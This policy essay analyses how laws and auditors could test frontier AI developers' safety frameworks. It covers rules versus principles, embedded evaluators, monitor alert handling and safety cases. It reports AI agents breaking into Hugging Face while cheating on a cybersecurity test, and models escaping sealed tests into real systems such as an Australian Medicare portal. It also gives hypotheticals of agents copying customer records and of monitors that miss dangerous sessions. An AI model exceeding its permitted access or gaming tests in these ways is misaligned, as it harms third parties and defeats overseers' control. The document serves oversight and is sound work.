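In the same article, ARI claims that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. The claim holds up well for California and New York. Both laws use the word "adequacy" only where they require a company to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively. A company can therefore comply by describing a poor review and then carrying it out.

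Two small qualifications apply. Both states define a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an Attorney General could argue that a document stating only good intentions is not a framework, but this argument would work only against nearly empty documents. A company that calls its safeguards adequate when it knows they are not may also have made a misleading statement, but punishing it for the statement would leave the weak safeguards in place. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which CSIS describes as similarly light except that it requires third-party evaluations.

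The claim is not true of all law. Article 55 expressly requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and protecting a model from theft is a safety practice on any ordinary reading. The article also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised, and has the Commission assess whether a provider that does not follow the code has found another adequate way to comply.

The Act's duty to mitigate risk requires more than a small reduction, because the duty would have almost no purpose if any reduction were enough. A defender of ARI could reply that "mitigate" only means "reduce", since the Act does not state how much risk may remain and the code lets each signatory write its own criteria for what is acceptable. But those criteria have to ensure that the risk is acceptable, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can reject a provider's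 judgement.

ARI is more convincing when it writes that no external standard prevented the leading developers from weakening or working around their commitments. Anthropic's revision took effect more than five months before the Commission could enforce Article 55. Even now, the Commission has a duty to enforce but no agreed measure of how much mitigation is enough. If it challenged a safeguard, it would have to prove, with evidence about that particular model, that the safeguard was inadequate. OSHA faced much the same task with BP's relief valves.

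## Three ways to write the test for a safety framework

A regulator could avoid OSHA's problem by specifying in advance how much mitigation is enough, but an AI regulator would first have to know what to specify. Schuett and colleagues therefore advised governments in 2024 to start with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier systems "to an acceptable level", and to make the law more specific as safety practices mature.

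The proposal to use principles requires officials and independent experts to watch closely how developers apply them, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Without this oversight, each developer would decide for itself what "acceptable" means.

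Schuett and colleagues asked, for each of nine safety practices, how exact a requirement could usefully be and whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. They would make reporting duties exact now, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They would keep requirements on capability thresholds and tests abstract, even in voluntary standards.

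Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that those regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than the AI industry.

### The seven assumptions

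The advice depends on seven assumptions. If any of them is wrong, its authors accept, a regime with more rules might be better.

| Assumption made in 2024 | How it stands at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly holds |
| Many safety practices are immature | Holds for tests and safeguards, much less for reporting |
| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Holds for work that needs access to the models, less for methods of proving safety |
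| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and the practices immature. It describes the effectiveness of safety frameworks as uncertain. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, and no standardised external audits exist. But some risks are better understood than others. Security engineers, for example, can give a much fuller explanation of how a thief might copy a model's weights than anyone can give of how a model might come to deceive its developer. The report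 also says that frameworks can help with risks that have a credible pathway to harm.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is good evidence that competition affects what developers promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also cites an argument by Schuett that pausing costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. This doesn't settle how to word the law because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, a company that would twist a principle might also game a rule.

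Developers have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers, so they are well placed to improve safety practices, but they have not always used what other industries know. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), engineers who assess systems such as aircraft flight controls, looked at AI frameworks in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. With one research programme as a partial exception, they found no mention of defences that are common in their field, such as an independent monitor that checks a system's behaviour while it runs.

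The assumption that regulators are good judges has the weakest support. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. But OSHA had an expert witness, a recommended figure and measurements of the pipes, and it still could not prove that BP's valves broke the law. Officials can probably recognise a very bad safeguard without a detailed rule, but in closer cases they need something to compare it with. This doubt matters more than the others because the scheme depends on officials' judgement until more exact rules arrive.

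### A rule for twelve companies

On Kaplow's reasoning, a rule must be used often enough to justify the work of writing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts only twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, which seems too few to warrant much rule-writing.

But a regulator may judge the same company many times. With the earlier invented figures (9 million more to write, 450,000 saved on each case), it would break even after 20 cases. That would take 20 months if it reviewed twelve frameworks once a year, four years if it reviewed only the five largest developers once a year, and five months if it checked every major release and each of the twelve companies made four a year.

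The rule also has to last that long. It pays for itself only if

useful life in years × cases per year × saving per case > extra cost of writing

With twelve cases a year, the rule saves 5.4 million annually, but if the regulator has to rewrite it from scratch every year, it loses 3.6 million a year. A reporting deadline is much cheaper to write. If it cost 500,000 more than the phrase "without undue delay" and saved the same amount per case as the rule, it would pay for itself by the second case. Regulators of a small industry therefore have reason to avoid exact rules that are expensive or short-lived, but little reason to avoid deadlines.

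Open-ended law is also easier to administer in a small industry. Five published decisions could cover almost half of the twelve companies, and officials could get to know every developer well. But if officials get too close to the developers, regulatory capture again becomes a risk.

### A minimum set by the government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards now and raise them in regular cycles. The standards would cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and systems that escape human control. Developers would still write their own frameworks and thresholds. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the minimum, a check that California does not have.

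The regulator would draw on developers' commitments, government testing and independent research, and could require more than the industry already does. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's. Once a safeguard's level of protection had become part of the minimum, a developer could not justify falling below it by pointing to a rival that had.

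That promise may be hard to keep, because the regulator would need a way to compare margins from one cycle to the next. Suppose it replaces a test on which models may score no more than 90% with a harder one on which they may score no more than 40%. The percentages don't show whether the new limit is stricter or looser.

A company that demonstrates stronger measures can also expect tougher requirements in the next cycle, which could make it reluctant to demonstrate them. The same worry arose in the BP case. But a company that already uses stronger measures might welcome a rule that forces its rivals to pay for them too.

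ARI's blueprint sets exact procedures. Developers would have to report a major change in the automation of their research within four business days, and an emergency order to stop a dangerous activity would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. But the blueprint leaves the regulator to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, so the problem of how to word the test remains.

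The blueprint gives a good reason not to wait. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases using criteria it has not specified. If so, officials are judging developers without a written standard, and publishing even an imperfect one would give developers more warning.

### An audit before release

Other advocates want to make safety a condition of release. An independent auditor would test each new model against an external standard, and the regulator could block any model that failed. The FAA approves airliners in much the same way. The main advantage is that the burden of proof would move from the regulator to the developer.

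Supporters argue that regulation can begin before the science is mature. Aviation and nuclear power had no mature safety science when governments began to regulate them, and compulsory standards pushed companies to develop it. The nuclear example supports this argument fairly well, because the NRC required state-of-the-art human-factors principles when the industry was departing from them in many ways.

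An auditor still needs a pass mark, and supporters have not settled which harms, at what probability, should stop a release. Without an answer, the gate could become either a formality or an indefinite ban. A gate also doesn't help when the company and the examiner make the same mistake, as happened in the certification of the 737 MAX. It may also come too late, because a model can do damage while only the developer's own staff are using it, which is why ARI would apply its standards to internal use.

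### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to giving any central regulator such power, partly because the industry could capture it. He also expects lawyers, doctors and other professions that AI threatens to lobby the regulator for rules that slow AI down. He adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may not fund these agencies. For example, the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips lacks the funding it needs despite support from both parties.

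He proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own standards. A developer could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by users who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of any private body it found negligent, and every developer that body had certified would lose this protection.

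The collective penalty gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use in an industry this small. A private body might have only three or four clients and depend on each for much of its income. The commission might also hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits over one company's failure. Developers could also decline to join and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

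Competition could still produce better tests than a single agency would, which is appealing while the methods are immature. But each private body would have to choose between exact and open-ended standards, and the public could end up with several answers to how safe a model must be.

### Safety cases

A regulator, an auditor or a private body could ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case suits an open-ended duty because the developer has to set out its reasoning, and an inspector can check that reasoning for weak steps.

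Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, so their warnings carry some weight. They see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. People who write a case to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching "defeaters" to the argument, which are specific doubts that the developer must either refute or openly accept as remaining risks. Someone can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is dangerous.

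Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops users from getting help with biological weapons, because expert testers failed to get past it in 40 hours. One defeater is that the testers may not have known enough biology to notice a useful partial answer. Another is that a real attacker could spread the request over several accounts. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. This test measured 40 hours of failed attempts by experts. Concluding that criminals will not get through requires a theory of how the two are connected, and AI testing mostly lacks such theories.

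They think outside testing can provide very little confidence, and warn that everyday methods do not scale to critical systems, where engineers may have to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of that rate from testing alone, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. The developer could run a million copies of an AI system at once and finish in about four months, but the result would mean little unless the tests resembled the conditions the system would later face, including people trying to make it fail.

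A safety case still needs a standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that carmakers can build their cases on an international standard, ISO 26262, and that British offshore operators have produced them under regulations since 1992. Frontier AI lacks comparable standards. Until they exist, an inspector may follow every step of a developer's argument that its model is "acceptably safe" and still disagree with the developer about what is acceptable.

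### One requirement in three versions

Any of these schemes could include a requirement that developers detect serious incidents and escalate them in time. It applies inside the company, before the statutory deadlines for reporting to the government begin. A legislature could word it in at least three ways (all the numbers here are invented):

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Open-ended duty | The developer must detect serious incidents and escalate them in time to prevent or limit harm. |
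| The same duty with guidance for inspectors | Inspectors trace recent alerts from detection to decision, interview the night staff and stage a mock incident without warning. They expect someone who can stop the system to understand an urgent alert within an hour, or a good reason why not. |
| Binding criterion | The monitor must flag an unauthorised action within 10 minutes. Someone with authority to stop the system must acknowledge the flag within 60 minutes. Every quarter, the developer must stage 20 mock incidents and flag at least 18. |

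A hypothetical developer runs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to do research overnight. A monitoring system reads their actions and sends about 300 alerts a night to one engineer, who may stop any agent.

In March, an agent tries to log in to another company's server. The monitor flags this after four minutes, but the engineer's phone is off and nobody sees the alert for five hours. The password is wrong, and the agent stops trying.

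In June, another agent tries the same thing and gets in. The monitor flags it after six minutes. The engineer acknowledges the alert 40 minutes later, mistakes it for part of a routine test and moves on to the next one. Three hours after that, the agent copies the other company's customer records. A colleague who arrives in the morning realises what has happened and stops the agent.

| Version | March: five hours unread, no harm | June: acknowledged in 40 minutes, records copied |
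|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty | Arguable. The developer replies that there was no harm to prevent. | Probably a breach, but the regulator must prove what "in time" required. |
| Duty with guidance | A clear weakness. Inspectors may differ over how firmly to respond. | A clear weakness. The engineer could not pick out or interpret the alert that mattered. |
| Binding criterion | A breach | No breach |

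The binding criterion gives the better answer in March, when only luck prevented harm, but the wrong one in June, because it measures whether someone acknowledged the alert, and the engineer did so without understanding it. HSE's inspectors find the same lack of understanding among chemical plant operators. The legislature could require the engineer to "understand" the alert, but someone would have to judge whether he did. If it instead limited the number of alerts per night, the developer could comply by making its monitor less sensitive.

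The mock incidents partly fix this, but a single round is weak evidence. A monitor that catches 80% of such incidents would still flag at least 18 out of 20, and so pass, about 21% of the time. One that catches 95% would fail about 8% of the time. Repeating the test helps a great deal, because the weaker monitor would pass four quarters in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

The costs to the regulator differ too. Suppose it reviews twelve developers once a year for three years:

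| Version | Staff-days to write | Staff-days per review | Three-year total | Three-year total with a complete rewrite each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty | 20 | 200 | 7,220 | Rewrite unnecessary |
| Duty with guidance | 500 | 60 | 2,660 | 3,660 |
| Binding criterion | 2,000 | 10 | 2,360 | 6,360 |

On these figures, the binding criterion is slightly cheaper than guidance if its numbers last three years, and much more expensive if they last one. The developer's costs are easier to predict under the criterion, because it can budget for a quarterly exercise. Under the open-ended duty, it may pay lawyers to interpret "in time" and still get the meaning wrong.

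A company that wants to comply only on paper can do so under any of the three. Under the open-ended duty, it can define "serious incident" so narrowly that it rarely has one. Under the guidance, it can prepare a polished procedure and coach the staff inspectors are likely to meet, but its response to a mock incident at three in the morning would be hard to fake. Under the binding criterion, it can have engineers acknowledge alerts with one click, or tune the monitor to recognise the kind of incident it stages for itself. The regulator could make such tuning harder by designing the mock incidents, which would again require people who know how real ones develop.

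### How fast a number can expire

That criterion sets numbers for minutes and mock incidents. A criterion based on a test of what models can do may be outdated within a year.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Suppose a regulator had ruled that month that any model scoring above 10% needed extra safeguards. That limit might have looked generous, at 20 times the best score. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the like-for-like measure.

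A threshold for extra safeguards fails when it no longer separates the models that need them from those that don't. This happens if every new model scores above 10%, including harmless ones. A model crossing the threshold is not in itself a failure, since the threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. Under a limit of 80%, the same model would therefore have both passed and failed. The regulator could specify the standard software, much as OSHA would have had to specify how to calculate pressure loss. But the regulator may care more about what a model can do with the best available supporting software, which keeps changing.

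A test can also set a threshold beyond what evaluators can reliably measure. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, two competent evaluators might reach different verdicts, even though the threshold is a precise number.

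Setting the limit far above current models doesn't help much when progress is exponential. If a measured ability doubles every D months, models reach a limit set at m times the present best after

D × log₂ m months

With a doubling time of four months, models reach a limit set at twice the current best in four months, and one set at eight times in a year. A limit meant to last three years would have to be set at 512 times the current best, and nobody could be confident that models below it were safe.

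Changes in how developers build models can make a threshold ineffective even sooner. According to Ball, many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them. Developers made these models much more capable through further training after the initial run, so the models were plainly at the frontier without crossing the thresholds.

These problems are a reason not to value exactness for its own sake. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a country's safety standards the highest rating for specificity if they are "comprehensive and highly specific". A country could earn that rating with a threshold that no longer measured anything useful. The framework also favours standards on advanced AI that are "detailed and adaptable", which is a better test, though one that is hard for a statute to meet.

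### What the law could fix now

A requirement is safest to fix when its content doesn't depend on what the next model can do. Several duties pass that test, and others pass it in part. The judgements below partly follow those of Schuett and colleagues:

| Requirement | Exact now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for filing documents and reporting known incidents | Yes | They depend on the calendar, not on a model's abilities |
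| Time-stamped records of alerts and responses | Yes | Inspectors need them under any wording |
| Limits for passing and failing, stated before a test | Yes for the duty to state them; no for the values | Nuclear companies already do this for simulator trials |
| A way for outsiders to report ordinary software flaws | Mostly | Software companies have established practices to copy |
| Protection of model weights | Partly | Security agencies have relevant experience, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood |
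| Protection against misuse | State the result, such as resistance to a given level of attack | The best techniques keep changing |
| Methods for testing dangerous capabilities | No | The best method can differ between models |
| Capability thresholds | No | Tests expire, and experts disagree about which safeguards each level needs |

The duties that are easiest to define precisely are mostly about paperwork and timing, so a law with only these duties would leave out the most important question, whether the safeguards work. But these duties would make the open-ended ones easier to enforce. An inspector who has the alert log and the pass mark the developer wrote down before the test has much less to argue about than one who has only the word "adequate".

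The 60-minute limit for acknowledging an alert is harder to classify, because people's reaction times change little but the harm an agent can do in an hour depends on how fast and capable it is. A limit that is short enough this year may be much too long next year. A legislature could give such a number an expiry date, perhaps 12 months ahead, and keep the open-ended duty in force alongside it. If the regulator failed to renew the number in time, the developer would still have to escalate incidents before they did harm, and could no longer use the old figure as an excuse.

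## Who would check an AI developer, and what they would need to know

Someone has to renew a limit when it expires or, if it lapses, apply the open-ended duty that remains. In the American nuclear industry, the NRC's own specialists can do both. For frontier AI, several bodies share the work, and most see only what the developer agrees to show them.

| Who checks | Access to the developer | What they can do about a problem |
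|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to the model | Order a recall or have the provider fined |
| State attorney general | Mainly through a lawsuit | Seek penalties |
| Government AI institute | By agreement | Advise and publish |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Under rules in the statute | Report |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Whatever the contract allows | Report, subject to redactions |

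Attorneys general tend to act late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI months later, in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", though a court may disagree.

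Government institutes can examine models earlier, but only with the developer's cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic on secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the two have so far tried this only on small systems outside commercial use.

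### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws but adds a compulsory yearly audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Act has detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The Act also requires developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff.

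Legislators postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and gave the state's attorney general sole power to seek penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation, as the local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported before the governor signed the bill. Developers will pay fees to cover the scheme's running costs.

The annual audit will make broken promises harder to hide, but it will do less about weak ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the Act's main duty as writing, publishing and carrying out a framework, so a developer can comply with a poor one, as it can in California. Brundage and colleagues see the same difficulty in any audit law, because existing regulations contain few substantive standards. A legislature therefore has to decide what auditors should measure a company against besides its own policies.

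California has started by setting rules for the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. CIO Dive reports that the bill sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the sponsor's office called SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation.

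Excluding unqualified auditors through a registry doesn't increase the number of qualified ones, and independence is hard to arrange in such a small industry. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, which is more than half of the twelve companies with published frameworks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of client. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

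### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

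Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more earlier that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". The argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, adds that much depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion, since a test just before release could not have caught the attack.

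Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results.

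OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Their terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and plans to assess the company's monitoring.
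- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves its staff and pays them nothing.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are its main audience, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

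Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

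The limits on conversation would worry an inspector most. HSE's specialists interviewed everyone from directors to operators because written procedures often differ from what people do. Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Either way, their former colleagues may now be less willing to speak frankly.

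As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

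Few people are involved. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 person-days over four months. This is a large improvement, but still for one set of questions at one company.

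### What an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it:

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some documents; a few key staff | Within three weeks of tests, no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; models the company did not mention |
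| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases, records of decisions; staff in several departments | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment |
| 3, high | Years | All models in full; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
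| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and premises, with several teams and unannounced visits | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At the second, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the samples are typical. Only the third and fourth levels are meant to catch determined fraud, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

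Their cost estimates are rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Companies this large should be able to afford that, but finding people who can do the work will be harder.

Judging from the published terms, Transluce's pilot falls between the first two levels. It includes safety-case documents, which belong to the second level, but allows only six weeks. Apollo's four months fit the second level better, although the restrictions on interviews count against that placement. The scale includes the internal messages that Von Arx missed only at the third level. Altman's September promise was therefore close to an audit that experts had described as barely possible. That is a reason to expect a gradual start, but not to call the pilots employee-like.

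Brundage and colleagues note that American regulators already embed inspectors at the largest banks and at nuclear plants, and suggest that an embedded AI auditor could similarly keep watch between formal reviews. They want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and list specialities in which an auditor might be certified, such as alignment and biosecurity. Neither list includes human factors, but they do expect auditors to ask staff how decisions are made in practice, as human-factors inspectors also do.

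### Two hundred people reading alerts

A hypothetical developer runs 2 million agent sessions a day, each a single task that an agent carries out from start to finish. Its monitor flags 1% of the sessions, or 20,000. If one person can review 100 flags a day, the developer needs 200 reviewers on duty every day. Since each reviewer works five days a week, it has to employ at least 280, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

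This assumes that the reviewers do the job well. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day has 3.6 minutes for each session, and some sessions will contain hours of an agent's work. Suppose 200 of the 2 million sessions are dangerous and the monitor flags 190 of them. The other 19,810 flags are false alarms, so each reviewer sees about one real case a day. If tired or bored reviewers dismiss 20% of the 190 real cases, they miss 38. The monitor missed another 10, so 48 of the 200 dangerous sessions go unnoticed.

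The developer could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it flags 0.5% of sessions and catches only 160 of the dangerous ones. The same 200 reviewers now have half as many flags and twice as long for each. If they dismiss only 5% of the real cases, they find 152, as many as before. An evaluator who tested only the monitor would see it catch 95% of the dangerous sessions at the first setting and 80% at the second, and would probably recommend the first.

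A human-factors specialist would test the monitor and the reviewers together. The developer could slip known cases into the queue and compare how many the reviewers catch early and late in a shift. The specialist would also check how the system handles a surge in flags. Two hundred reviewers can just keep up with 20,000 flags a day, so if a faulty software update produces 5,000 extra flags on a Monday, the backlog never clears. With 20 more reviewers, it clears in two and a half days, which could still be far too slow for urgent cases unless the system puts them first.

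Escalation and handover need the same attention. A reviewer who finds a dangerous session has to know who can stop the agent, and that person has to respond. If the shift ends halfway through an investigation, the next reviewer needs to know what the first has ruled out. An inspector could ask staff to walk through a recent case, then compare their account with the time-stamped records.

The parallel between these reviewers and control-room operators is an inference from the similarity of their work, and it doesn't justify applying the same alarm limits. The chemical industry's benchmark of one alarm every ten minutes is for an operator who is also running a plant, so it would be a poor limit for people whose whole job is reading alerts.

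### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into real organisations' systems. In a case OpenAI describes, the models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had connected them. The made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site.

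An investigator could put this down to human error and stop there. A human-factors inspector would want to know why the mistake was easy to make and hard to notice:

- Did the screen show whether the test was really cut off from the internet, or only which setting someone had chosen? The light at Three Mile Island had the second fault.
- Did a second person, or an automatic check, try to reach the outside world before the test began?
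- Did anyone have to compare the made-up names with real ones?
- Was anyone watching the test who could recognise a real website and stop the model?
- If two organisations ran the test together, did each assume that the other had checked the connection?

These questions are inferred from other industries, and the public accounts don't contain answers to all of them. The last question will matter more as developers bring in more outside testers, because every extra organisation adds a handover.

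The second episode concerns what happens after an incident. OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government website, a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and there was a delay before OpenAI told the government. An inspector would begin by dividing such a delay into stages. In an invented case with the same outline, the stages might be:

| Stage | Finished | Hours taken |
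|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the access | Saturday, 02:00 | – |
| A reviewer opens the flag | Saturday, 09:00 | 7 |
| An engineer realises that the system is real and belongs to a government | Monday, 15:00 | 54 |
| Lawyers approve a statement | Thursday, 17:00 | 74 |
| The company reaches the right official | Friday, 10:00 | 17 |

Better detection would save almost no time here. The company would save much more by giving someone authority to act at weekends, keeping a list of government contacts, and sending a short warning before the lawyers have agreed on the full account. The actual delay may have had different causes, which an inspector with access to interviews and message records could find.

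### When software does the watching

Human-factors methods were developed for people at control panels, but software does much of the monitoring at AI companies, so the objection that inspectors would be studying the wrong thing is partly right. If a software monitor stops an agent within a second, human reaction time doesn't matter. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas tired human reviewers will make different ones, and it takes an AI specialist to test for that.

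Automation still leaves work for people, and some of it is harder. Suppose the developer adds a second AI system that closes 90% of the 20,000 daily flags, leaving 2,000, which 20 reviewers can handle. If the system wrongly closes 5% of the 190 real cases, it misses about ten a day. Staff who recheck 2% of the 18,000 closed flags will read 360 a day and find a missed case about once every five days. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing, they may well stop reading carefully, and an evaluator who visits for two days will probably find nothing either.

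The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. An AI specialist can measure how often such output is wrong, but it is a human-factors question how to present it so that three people with six days can spot the errors. A lead auditor could hire someone to answer that question, just as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to hire biosecurity specialists.
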